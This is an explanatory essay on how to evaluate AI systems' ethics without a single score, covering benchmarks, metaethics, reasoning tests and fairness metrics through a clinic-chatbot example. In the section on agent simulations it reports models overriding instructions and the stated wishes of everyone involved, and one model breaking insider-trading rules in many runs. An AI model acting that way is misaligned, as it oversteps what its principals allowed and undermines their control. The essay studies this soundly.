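# How to judge whether an AI system is ethical without a single score

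## Three questions about an AI system's ethics, and why people want a number

Moral evaluation of artificial intelligence means judging how an AI system behaves by moral standards. An evaluator may ask whether the system tells the truth, keeps a confidence, treats men and women alike or refuses to help with fraud. Researchers have discussed such tests since at least 2000, and interest has grown quickly now that people take advice from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

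People who ask about an AI system's ethics usually want to know whether it is ethical, whether it is more ethical than some other system, or whether it is ethical enough to use. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

### Two chatbots and a clinic

Suppose a clinic is choosing between two chatbots to answer patients' messages at night. One patient writes that she can't afford her blood-pressure tablets and has been taking half the dose. Another wants help with his sleep and asks the chatbot not to tell his doctor about his drinking.

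To find out whether one of the chatbots is ethical, the clinic has to decide what counts as treating such patients decently, and then read many of the chatbot's replies. It does not need a second chatbot to do this. But it may not get a yes or no answer. A chatbot that is candid with most patients and misleads a few is not plainly ethical or unethical, and the clinic would do better to record what the chatbot did and how often.

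For the comparison, both chatbots must get the same messages under the same conditions. A reader can often tell which of two replies is better without a settled view on whether either is good, so in one respect this is the easier question. It turns hard when one chatbot is more honest about risks and the other handles suicidal patients with more care. Then the clinic has to judge how much the one matters against the other, and no further pile of replies will settle that. (The better of two chatbots may also be a bad one.)

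Whether a chatbot is ethical enough depends on facts that aren't in the transcripts, such as who writes to it at three in the morning, whether a nurse checks its replies, what happens to a patient after a bad one, and what patients would do without it. The same chatbot might be good enough to explain a leaflet but unfit to answer questions about an overdose.

Published lists of these questions tend to leave out the last one. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2022) gives two questions that sound coherent at first glance: how often a model picks the "correct" option in some context, and whether its decisions are more ethical than another model's. He and the computer scientist Sasha Luccioni add a third, whether a model becomes more moral with further training, which compares the model with an earlier version of itself. Neither list includes the question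 the clinic has to answer, whether a system is ethical enough.

The three questions are about the chatbot's conduct, and the evidence for them is what it does and what follows from it. How a company makes and sells the chatbot raises separate moral questions. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of attempts to build machines that act ethically, describe a simple assembly-line robot that takes over a person's job. The robot does nothing right or wrong at its station, but the worker still has to look for another job. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, point to the environmental cost of the computing power that ever larger models consume, and to the researchers in poorer regions who have no access to that power. A process with such harms could still produce a chatbot that treats people well,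 and the reverse is also possible. Judging the process would require other evidence, such as contracts, energy bills and the sources of the training data.

### What a benchmark is, and what people do with the score

AI researchers settle most arguments about performance with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases and a rule for scoring a system's answers. ImageNet, the standard example, contains over 14 million labelled photographs, and a model's score is how often its label for a picture matches the one in the collection. Because everyone uses the same pictures and scoring rule, laboratories can compare results with each other and check whether this year's model beats last year's.

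LaCroix and Luccioni trace the practice of measuring models on set tasks to the beginnings of the field. They also cite an analysis by Abeba Birhane and colleagues of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers, in which performance was the most common value, present in 87% of them. To researchers with that training, it seems obvious to judge a system's morals by collecting morally charged cases, settling the acceptable answers and counting the matches, which gives a score such as 83%.

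Such a number is useful to several people, and anyone can use it to rank systems. But the ranking reflects only what the scoring rule covers. In LaCroix and Luccioni's ImageNet example, researchers count a model that gains 0.5 points of accuracy after a month of computing as "better" than one that gains 0.45 points after a week.

Developers can also train toward a score. They adjust the system, run the test again and keep the changes that raised the result. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar emphasize this use in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers that test the moral abilities of language models. Checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a developer with a good checker can train a system to give better answers. They also think that current models understand much more about morality than they act on, which would make a good moral test worth having for the training alone. But a developer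 who trains on a bad test will build its faults into the system.

Buyers also want a number. The manager of the clinic will not read ten thousand transcripts, but she can read "83, against 79 for the competitor". Companies have a reason to supply the figure because, as LaCroix and Luccioni note, consumers are likely to trust a product more if they know that moral principles constrain it. They add that self-driving cars complicate this. Suppose the right thing for a car to do, with five pedestrians ahead and a barrier to the side, is to hit the barrier and kill its passenger. Few people want to buy that car, so a manufacturer would earn more from one that always protects its passengers, and would have a strong incentive to describe that car as ethical.

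### Construct and reference standard

Someone has to make two decisions before there is a score. One is about the construct, which is the property a test is supposed to measure, such as honesty, as distinct from the test result. This distinction matters when two tests have the same label, because they may measure different properties.

"Moral competence," for example, has several definitions. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* uses it to mean deliberating consistently about ethical problems, in terms of the stages of moral development that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described. It tests the chatbot with a questionnaire that Georg Lind designed for people, which has two stories, one about a doctor with a life-or-death decision and one about workers and illegal conduct, with twelve statements on each. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy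 and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, the philosopher Joshua May uses the term to mean producing morally appropriate outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations. He contrasts this with moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs for whatever reason.

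A chatbot could do well by one of these definitions and badly by another. May's is the one worth keeping because it distinguishes a system that gives an acceptable answer for the reasons that make it acceptable from one that has just seen the question before. But a clinic that reads "high moral competence" in a brochure can't tell which of the three the vendor measured.

The other decision is which reference standard to judge a system's answers against. It may be expert judgement, public opinion, the law or a written set of values. Machine-learning researchers often call this standard the "ground truth", a term that implies that a correct answer exists. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 papers they examined compared models' judgements with a reference standard, ranging from the answers of paid online workers to those of experts. A chatbot's score of 83% therefore means 83% agreement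 with the chosen standard, so it helps to know whose judgements that standard reflects.

### Theories, facts and plural values

Moral philosophy does not supply a single agreed standard. Philosophers usually sort ethical theories into three families, which disagree about small cases as well as large ones. They may disagree, for example, about a chatbot that tells a frightened patient the lump she describes is certainly harmless, when it has no grounds to say so.

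Consequentialists judge an act by its outcome. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, favour whatever produces the most well-being overall. They would weigh the patient's good night's sleep against the chance that she puts off seeing a doctor.

Duty-based theorists, or deontologists, judge an act by whether it follows moral rules and respects people's rights. They would object to the falsehood itself, even if the lump turned out to be harmless.

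Virtue theorists start with the character of whoever acts, and call an act good when it shows virtues such as honesty or kindness. They would ask what an honest and kind doctor would have told her, and look at the reasons behind the reply as well as its words.

Virtue ethics fits machines awkwardly, since it is unclear whether a machine has a character. Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on ethical machines and found none that relied on virtue ethics alone. Yet giving language models something like virtues now seems to be the training approach that works best. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar counts this among the puzzles that the new systems pose for philosophers.

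The disagreement may matter less in practice than philosophical debates suggest. Theorists from all three families would have a chatbot send an overdose patient to hospital, and Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that in many fields the public and the experts largely agree on what decent behaviour is. How often a system faces cases where people disagree depends on where it is used. A medical chatbot will face them fairly often, in questions about the end of life.

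Philosophers also disagree about what moral claims are. Moral realists hold that "it is wrong to deceive patients" states a fact, and is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it. Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this kind. Some conclude that all moral claims are false, and others that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false. The issue doesn't arise when labeling a picture of a giraffe, because there is a fact about what the picture shows that the label can match. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can benchmark ethics, partly because of this difference.

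Value pluralism is the separate view that there are several basic values and no single one from which the rest derive. On this view, honesty and comfort, for instance, each matter in their own right. A realist can accept this, since it might be a fact that there are several basic values.

Value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, is different from what Snoswell and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism", the observation that reasonable people disagree about morality. Because people disagree, a tester has to decide whose judgement to use as the reference standard. Value pluralism creates a problem even when only one person is judging. The patient with the lump may want both the truth and some comfort, and if a chatbot gives her more of one and less of the other, there may be no common unit in which to add them up.

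### From the moral Turing test to tests of reasoning

In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral version of the Turing test. In the original, a computer passes if human judges cannot tell its replies from a person's. The moral version limits the conversation to morality. Because judges might recognize a machine if its answers were better than a person's, the three researchers also suggested a version in which judges say which set of answers is more moral. Neither version settles whether a system that passes is ethical enough for any particular use. For a long time, no machine was capable enough to make the test interesting. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) reports what it describes as the first such test on a large language model.

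In 2016 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put the Moral Machine online, a game in which people choose who should die when a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident: passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old. The scenarios derive from the trolley problem, introduced by Philippa Foot in 1967, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one. The Moral Machine surveyed people, and some of its creators suggested using the aggregated answers to automate such decisions. LaCroix objects that the data show only which outcomes people say they prefer.

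The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, was a full benchmark, with a large stock of short scenarios labeled by paid online workers. Some of the scenarios were written around particular theories, such as utilitarianism and deontology. A later audit disputed many of the labels. The field grew fast after that. Snoswell and colleagues count 2 papers from 2020, 4 from 2022, 14 from 2023 and 34 from 2024. All but one of the papers they surveyed tested the verdicts that models gave.

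In 2025 and 2026, several groups focused on how models reason about moral questions. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the research group MINT Lab, Kilov and colleagues tested, among other things, whether a model can pick out the morally relevant features of a situation and recognize when it lacks the information to judge. *MoReBench* (Chiu, 2026) is a benchmark for the process of moral reasoning. It scores answers with rubrics, which list points that a good answer should contain or avoid. MINT Lab reports that the rubrics contain 23,018 expert-written points for 1,000 scenarios. In *Nature*, also in 2026, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini called for adversarial tests, with questions that are not in any model's training data, before anyone credits a language model with moral competence.

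People who work on such tests still disagree about what current systems can do. Lazar thinks they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. May, who worked on the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter that he does not believe the systems have moral competence. These views may be compatible, because Lazar is talking about how well the models reason when someone gives them a moral problem, while May wants evidence that the relevant considerations produce the answer.

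## Choosing what to evaluate: answers, reasons, conduct or effects

An evaluator can look at four things in the case of the patient who asks the clinic's chatbot not to tell his doctor about his drinking. She can describe the case to the chatbot and ask whether a nurse who got such a message should pass it on. She can ask for the reasons behind the answer. She can give the chatbot access to the patient's medical notes, send it his message and see whether it records his drinking there. Or she can find out, some months later, what happened to him.

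The results can conflict. A chatbot might answer that the nurse should keep the confidence, argue well for that, and then record the drinking anyway because it has instructions to keep the notes complete. The man might even benefit if his doctor then takes him off a sleeping pill that is dangerous with alcohol. Before calling this chatbot trustworthy or untrustworthy, an evaluator has to decide which of these results she means.

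### Verdicts on described cases

Most researchers have looked at verdicts, which are a system's answers when asked whether a described act is right or wrong. Verdicts are easy to collect and score. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 used a fixed set of cases, ranging from 8 medical vignettes to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. Just over half used artificial dilemmas.

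A system's verdicts show whether it reproduces the judgements that people make about moral cases. A chatbot that says it is acceptable to read patients' messages aloud in the waiting room is unfit for the clinic, whatever else it can do. But Kilov and colleagues point out that predicting people's judgements is different from reasoning well. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would not be good at maths, because it would repeat their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

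A tidy written case also removes much of the work of finding the relevant facts. The woman who takes half her tablets may mention it in the ninth line of a message about appointment times, whereas a vignette would contain little else. Snoswell and colleagues compare testing with such cases to doing 99% of the work for the model and then marking it on the last 1%.

Even a system that gives excellent verdicts may not act on them. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan distinguish moral judgement (evaluating the moral qualities of an option), assessment (comparing options by those qualities) and choice (choosing one of them), though in one passage they include comparison in judgement. In their example, a user asks a chatbot to make pornography from a photograph of his former partner. The chatbot makes a moral judgement when it retrieves the information that creating revenge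 porn is wrong. It makes a moral choice when it refuses, although it could have produced the pictures.

Benchmarks for language models mostly test judgement, according to Dennis and colleagues. That matters because models don't reliably act on what they understand about morality, as Snoswell and colleagues noted.

### The reasons behind a verdict

Suppose both of the clinic's chatbots advise the woman taking half doses to ring the pharmacy in the morning. One does so because her blood pressure may be rising and the pharmacist may know of a cheaper tablet, and the other because it ends most of its answers that way. They may advise the next patient differently, and the clinic would have some warning of this if it had checked their reasons.

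Dennis and colleagues think testers should require reasons, partly because people disagree about hard cases. Someone who would have chosen differently can still accept that a machine chose competently if they can see which moral theory or order of priorities it used. When every option is bad, the reasons also show what the machine was prepared to give up.

A model's stated reason may have nothing to do with its verdict. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 33 papers asked models for justifications and 27 evaluated the quality of their reasoning, but none investigated whether the verdicts were based on the justifications. A model can settle on an answer and then write a fitting argument for it, as people also do. A good argument is therefore evidence that the system can produce good arguments, not that it used them to reach its answer. To find out whether the argument determines what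 the system does, a tester has to change the facts the argument relies on and see if the answer changes too.

Results also depend on how the tester asks. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used 100 dilemmas from MoReBench, the benchmark with expert-written rubrics. When three leading models wrote an ordinary analysis of each dilemma, they scored 68% to 72% against the philosophers' rubrics. When the models wrote their own rubrics, these covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. For four much smaller models, the same change raised the figure from under 60% to over 80%.

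Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that earlier testers underrated the models, since no single essay is likely to include every relevant consideration. They also accept that listing considerations and organizing them into a sound answer are different tasks. The clinic's patients will get answers, so the lower figures are more relevant to the clinic.

### When the relevant facts are hard to find

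Kilov and colleagues broke moral reasoning into five tasks and tested each. Given a case, a system had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh their importance, give the moral reason each one matters, combine the reasons into an overall judgement, and recognize what further information it would need.

They gave these tasks to lay people and to six language models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. They picked the best human answer to each case, showed answers in pairs to 590 assessors recruited online, and asked which answer was better at each of the five tasks. From these choices they estimated a coefficient for every model, with the lay people's answers fixed at zero. GPT-4o's coefficient for identifying features was 0.33, which means an assessor would prefer its answer to the human one about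 58% of the time.

No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five.

For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new cases from unpublished stories of everyday life. They removed morally loaded words that might prompt a particular response and left the relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. They also added answers from nine professional philosophers and recruited 586 new assessors. The table gives the coefficients for the two tasks on which models fell behind. A dash means no significant difference from the lay people.

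| Model | Identifying features, published cases | Identifying features, new cases | Weighing features, published cases | Weighing features, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | – | 0.28 | – |
| o1 | 0.24 | – | 0.25 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 | 0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 | – | −0.17 |

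Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from winning about 53% of comparisons with the human answer to winning about 41%. That drop is real but moderate, and three of the six models did not fall significantly below the lay people on either task. No model differed significantly from the lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. A single score for "moral reasoning" would have hidden differences between skills, such as those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was poor at finding the relevant features but better than the lay people at recognizing what information was missing.

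It is hard to tell what caused the reversal, because the new cases were noisier than the old ones and also could not have been in any model's training data. A model that had memorized the published cases would have lost that advantage even if the new ones had been no noisier. It is also unclear why the philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task. Philosophical training may not help with everyday cases, or lay assessors may not reward what it adds.

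Newer models may cope better with irrelevant information. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of eight models on cases padded with irrelevant details and old chat histories. The padding often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. But Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. The comparison is loose because these were separate tests, but a model could perhaps list the right facts and still reach a verdict influenced by the wrong ones. I would be cautious about inferring from either ability, listing relevant facts or judging by them, that a model has the other.

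### Performance, competence and unseen cases

The paper by Haas and colleagues in *Nature* focuses on the difference between moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from her use of it on a particular occasion.

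When a person speaks or judges well, we usually assume she is competent. Assuming the same of a language model is risky because of what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. A good answer may come from reasoning about the moral problem or from reproducing patterns in the training data, and a tester who sees only the answer cannot tell which. Most well-known moral problems are online, along with centuries of commentary, so Haas and colleagues called for questions that don't appear in the training data. According to UAB Reporter, one of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

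They also ask testers to deal with moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations can bear on a case and that their force depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if it keeps a surprise party secret. Whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose test questions with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not. A competent system should change its answer when the surprise party becomes an affair, and keep it when Monday becomes Tuesday. (They name a third problem, that moral standards vary between cultures, which affects the choice of a reference standard.)

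The clinic's manager might object that she doesn't care why the chatbot gets things right. People rely on thermometers that understand nothing about fever, and if the chatbot sends every overdose patient to hospital, those patients are safe whether or not it understood anything.

Haas and colleagues reply that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". The manager has seen the chatbot handle the messages in her test, but next winter's patients will write different ones. If the chatbot did well because it responded to the danger in each message, it should also handle new messages that contain the same danger. But if it relied on the word "overdose", which appeared in every test message, it may fail a patient who writes that she has "taken the whole packet".

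I think the reply succeeds for the night-time chatbot, but it makes competence valuable only as evidence. The manager doesn't need that evidence when she can test nearly everything a system will face. If a chatbot only explains six leaflets, for example, she could check its answers to the questions patients ask about them. The wider the range of messages, the less she can learn from a sample of good answers alone. In either case she will be looking at behaviour, but to test for competence she has to vary the messages systematically and include some where the right answer changes.

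### What a system does when it can act

Language models increasingly work as agents that send messages, change records or operate equipment. A tester can put an agent in a simulated job and watch what it does. This provides evidence of moral choice, in Dennis and colleagues' sense, that no number of verdicts can provide.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) gave nine models three such jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, it works in technical support and can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost. In the third, it works for a financial service. A prospective customer wants a direct answer about how the company uses data, but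 the model's instructions are to send a link to the privacy policy.

Libert and colleagues tested whether each model chose coherently in these dilemmas, without specifying which choice was right. They wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, and raised the stakes in five steps. In the first job, the stakes ranged from a contained leak to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran every combination 100 times. A model could reasonably start to intervene once the leak was bad enough, but a change of wording should not have affected its choice.

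With the stakes held constant, changes in wording shifted how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the same action by up to 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had gaps of more than 50 points in at least one job. Good results in one job also did not carry over to the next. On a 0-to-1 scale for coherent choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the question about data.

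These results support Haas and colleagues' worry about unseen cases, since good conduct in one setting was a poor guide to conduct in another. They also illustrate how little coherence has to do with being right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the customer's question about data almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed its instructions to hold back in 85% to 90% of runs, yet their coherence scores were nearly the same, at 0.81 and 0.80. Libert and colleagues call what they measure "moral competence", but it is a weaker property than the one Haas and colleagues describe, because a system could be perfectly consistent for bad reasons.

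Some versions did have a clear answer, in which everyone involved wanted the same thing and the model had permission to do it. In one of these, the legal team had told the model that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still insisted on giving her the details. An evaluator who had only asked the model whether honesty matters would have had no reason to expect this.

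A simulation leaves things out as well. The customer has nothing to lose, and each of these jobs followed a scripted history to one choice between two options. Real agents make many decisions in a row and can often find a third option. Three jobs are also a small sample.

### What happens to the people affected

The clinic ultimately wants to know how the chatbot will affect its patients. Dennis and colleagues cite medical reports of people harmed after taking chatbots' advice, including one patient with bromide poisoning and another for whom ChatGPT delayed the diagnosis of a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood supply to part of the brain). A test of moral verdicts would probably have missed both cases, because the harm seems to have come from poor medical advice rather than mistaken moral views.

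Such reports show that a kind of harm can happen, but not how often it does, because they leave out everyone who asked a similar question and got help. They also rarely show what the patient would have done without a chatbot. To measure the chatbot's effect, the clinic could turn it on for some nights and off for others, chosen at random, and compare how many patients end up in hospital. But that would take months and expose patients to a system that nobody has yet found safe. Serious harm may also be too rare in a single clinic for a difference to appear.

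Outcomes partly depend on luck, too. If a patient ignores reckless advice and comes to no harm, the chatbot deserves no credit. And if the patient with the lump turns out to be healthy, the outcome won't show that the chatbot was wrong to reassure her without any basis. An evaluator who looks only at effects in practice adopts a consequentialist view of ethics.

The effects also depend on who acts on the output. Dennis and colleagues distinguish machines that make decisions from machines that help a person decide, and illustrate the second with a case from the literature. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some to stay alive. Carla has insulin in her house, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter. If a machine only advises Hal, he must decide whether to break in and do it himself. A household robot that could force the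 door would need a different test because, as Dennis and colleagues note, the right thing for a person to do may be wrong for a machine in the same circumstances.

Many systems fall between the two. The clinic might have the chatbot draft replies for a nurse to approve. Dennis and colleagues observe that people implicitly assume the human in such arrangements will do some moral reasoning of her own before anything happens. But a nurse with forty drafts waiting at three in the morning may approve them unread, which leaves the chatbot making the decisions. An evaluator would notice this only by watching the nurse as well as the chatbot.

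### One property, several measures

Suppose the clinic has decided to evaluate the chatbot's conduct, and only for fairness. The chatbot sorts messages into urgent and not urgent, and a nurse immediately calls everyone whose message it flags as urgent. The clinic wants it to treat patients over 65 and younger patients alike, but that goal is still not specific enough to measure.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. In any group of people, four quantities are tied together:

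FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, here the share of the group's messages that really are urgent.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged messages that really are urgent.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of urgent messages that the chatbot fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-urgent messages that it flags by mistake.

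The formula follows from counting. Suppose each group sends 1,000 messages, and the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 for both groups. Half of the older patients' messages are urgent, so p is 0.5. The chatbot flags 400 of those 500 urgent messages. These 400 are 80% of all its flags, so it flags 500 messages, 100 of them by mistake. The older patients send 500 non-urgent messages, so the false positive rate is 100/500, or 0.20.

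Among the younger patients, 200 of the 1,000 messages are urgent, so p is 0.2. The chatbot flags 160 of the 200 urgent messages, and these make up 80% of its 200 flags. The other 40 flags are mistakes, so it wrongly flags 40 of the 800 non-urgent messages, a rate of 0.05.

A flag is therefore equally likely to be correct for both groups, and the chatbot misses the same share of emergencies in both. But an older patient who has no urgent problem is four times as likely as a younger one to get an alarming phone call in the middle of the night.

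The clinic could adjust the chatbot until the false positive rate was 0.20 for both groups, while still missing a fifth of emergencies. Among the younger patients, it would then flag 160 non-urgent messages along with the 160 urgent ones, so only half its flags would be right, and the unfairness would now be in the PPV. If the base rates differ, and the chatbot catches some emergencies but also flags some messages by mistake, it cannot have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate for both groups.

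Each measure matches a complaint that somebody could reasonably make. The nurse wants a flag to mean the same thing whoever sent the message, which is what PPV measures. A patient having a stroke cares about the false negative rate, and a patient asking about a repeat prescription cares about the false positive rate, because a needless call could wake them. The clinic has to decide which kind of unequal treatment would be worst before it can measure whether the chatbot is fair. Data on the harm from missed emergencies and the distress from needless calls may help with that decision, but can't settle it.

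### Stating what the evaluation is about

Dennis and colleagues reviewed existing benchmarks for machine ethics and concluded that all of them still face four challenges. Testers should specify which ability they are evaluating, and whether a machine or a person will act on the output. They should also identify which moral considerations ought to count. Builders of such machines have not agreed on these. Most include health and safety, some include privacy, and one system includes a robot's readiness for its tasks, which governs how often it recharges, as an ethical principle. Testers also need a way to score cases that have no single correct answer. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should allow a range of acceptable outcomes, though someone still has to decide which outcomes are acceptable.

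They also warn that developers change a chatbot's weights, safety rules and hidden instructions, often without changing its name, so a result from March may not hold in May. They recommend that testers record the date, version and full configuration, save the outputs, and repeat the test later to measure drift.

Changing one setting can greatly change how a model behaves. Libert and colleagues ran an insider-trading scenario on several models at different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6, so a report that named the model but not the temperature could have contained either figure.

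Before writing the first test case, an evaluator should be able to complete this sentence: "I am evaluating [property] of [system version] in [use] for [people]." For the clinic, an adequate description might be that it is testing how often the chatbot flags non-urgent messages by mistake, for patients over and under 65. The description would also specify the version and settings the clinic will install, and that a nurse telephones everyone whose message is flagged.

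## Choosing a standard to judge the system against

To count the chatbot's false alarms, the clinic needs someone to decide which messages really were urgent. A nurse can do that from the records a few weeks later, when she can see who had a stroke and who only wanted a repeat prescription. But she can't tell from the records whether the chatbot should have kept quiet about a patient's drinking. Somebody has to judge that, so the chatbot's score will depend on whom the clinic asks.

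### The argument that nobody can benchmark ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni think this problem makes an ethics benchmark impossible. They drafted the argument in 2022 and published it in 2025. In steps, it goes like this:

1. A benchmark scores a system by comparing its answers with a ground truth, meaning the answers that are in fact correct.
2. In ethics, the ground truth would have to consist of moral facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them. A researcher who offers an ethics benchmark therefore assumes moral realism, and also assumes that people can find out what the moral facts are.
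3. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, and AI researchers have done nothing to earn either.
4. The answers that researchers actually use come from people, often from surveys or paid labelers.
5. So an "ethics benchmark" measures how far a system agrees with those people.

The argument does not require realism to be false. If moral claims only express attitudes, a benchmark could at most measure how well a system's answers fit somebody's attitudes. If all moral claims are false, as error theorists think, there are no correct answers to match. LaCroix and Luccioni don't say which view is right. They object that researchers assume realism without noticing, and that companies can then advertise a product as ethical on that basis.

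They have become slightly more careful about what this shows. The 2022 draft by LaCroix and Luccioni promised to use metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, "to show why it is impossible to benchmark ethical behaviour". In the published version, the same part of the paper promises only to show that researchers take contested claims for granted, though the abstract still calls a benchmark impossible. (They have a separate argument from rare situations, which concerns how much any test can cover.)

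### The Moral Machine and the trouble with dilemmas

One case study is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars that cannot avoid an accident. It had collected nearly 40 million data points when its creators published the results in 2018. Players tended to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. To turn this into a benchmark, a researcher would give the same accidents to a car's software and measure how closely its choices matched the players' average.

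Suppose a manufacturer compares its car's choices with those of players in an online game, gets a high score for agreement and advertises the car as more ethical than a competitor's. The score measures agreement with people who had an internet connection and chose to play. It doesn't show that the car's choices are right, because people may want a car to do something it shouldn't. For example, the game made players choose between fit and less fit people, and between people of high and low social status. If most players had saved executives over cleaners, that would be a poor reason to build the preference into a car.

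Edmond Awad, one of the creators, has said the original purpose was purely descriptive. But LaCroix points out that a month after the results appeared, Awad and two co-authors published a proposal for a "voting-based system for ethical decision making" that relied on the same data.

More generally, LaCroix also thinks that scoring answers to moral dilemmas is a category mistake, because a dilemma has no right answer by design. Most people say they would pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. Far fewer say they would push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same. Philosophers compare the two cases to find out what explains the difference. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case while writing about abortion, where it was useful because readers have fewer settled feelings about trolleys. According to LaCroix, the comparison supports only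 the conditional conclusion that if you have certain intuitions about the cases, then a particular principle explains them.

That is a fair description of how philosophers use dilemmas, but the purpose of a question doesn't settle whether it has an answer. Many utilitarians think the right answer in the footbridge case is to push. LaCroix allows in a footnote that dilemmas could serve as tests if someone had established that a utility calculus was the correct theory. A true category mistake, like asking how much the number seven weighs, would still be a mistake if we learned more.

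The trouble with dilemmas seems to be that nobody has answers that others must accept. That is reason enough to keep them out of a test that marks answers right or wrong, but a test can use other material. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 24 of the 69 papers used staged everyday scenarios and 14 used cases from real life.

### Impossible, or only mislabelled?

An anti-realist might answer that, since there are no moral facts, data on what people accept are the closest thing to a measure of ethical behaviour. LaCroix considers this reply and says it is "true, but it is also beside the point". What worries him is that researchers believe they are measuring moral facts when they are measuring opinions. This concedes a lot. If the fault lies in the label, then a better label would correct it, and the car's manufacturer could honestly advertise "83% agreement with players of the Moral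 Machine". (It would probably sell fewer cars.)

LaCroix and Luccioni discuss a similar objection. A vision system can learn to tell unicorns from horses even though unicorns don't exist, so perhaps a system can learn morality even if there are no moral facts. They reply that the unicorn labels describe real drawings, and that people can have accurate data about fictional things when they broadly agree about them. But people also broadly agree about many moral cases. Hardly anyone thinks the chatbot may sell patients' messages to a newspaper, for example. LaCroix and Luccioni would say that a test made of such cases measures social conventions, and they may be right, but a clinic would still want to know how its chatbot scored.

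Anti-realists make moral judgements too. Someone who thinks moral claims express attitudes can still believe that telling a patient the truth is better than telling a comforting lie, give reasons for that, and change her mind when she hears better reasons. She can judge a chatbot's replies by this standard. The only thing she denies is that her judgements record facts independent of everyone's attitudes. An error theorist has more difficulty, because he must say that "this chatbot is ethical" is false of every chatbot, but he could still count the patients a chatbot had misled.

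For realists, the difficulty is finding out what the moral facts are. Image recognition has a milder version of this problem because people also supply its labels, and LaCroix and Luccioni report that an average of 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. Researchers can find such errors by looking at the picture again. Checking a moral label takes longer, but rereading the case, looking for missing facts and listening to someone who disagrees sometimes change a careful person's mind.

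A tester can also avoid much of the philosophy by choosing cases on which the main theories agree. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that different theories often prescribe the same action, possibly for different reasons. Agreement doesn't prove that a judgement is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that until about 150 years ago, people in large parts of the world agreed that slavery was acceptable. That is a reason for humility about all moral judgements, including those people make about each other, and not just about benchmarks.

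Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that the philosophical difficulties may have little practical importance, provided that developers limit a machine's decisions to mundane matters. A chatbot that explains six leaflets meets this condition, but the night-time chatbot doesn't, because patients can write to it about anything. Making it refuse every disputed question would not free it from ethical decisions, since, as Tolmeijer and colleagues say, a decision not to act also has a moral side. A patient who asks at three in the morning whether she may stop her treatment, and gets no answer, has to wait until the clinic opens.

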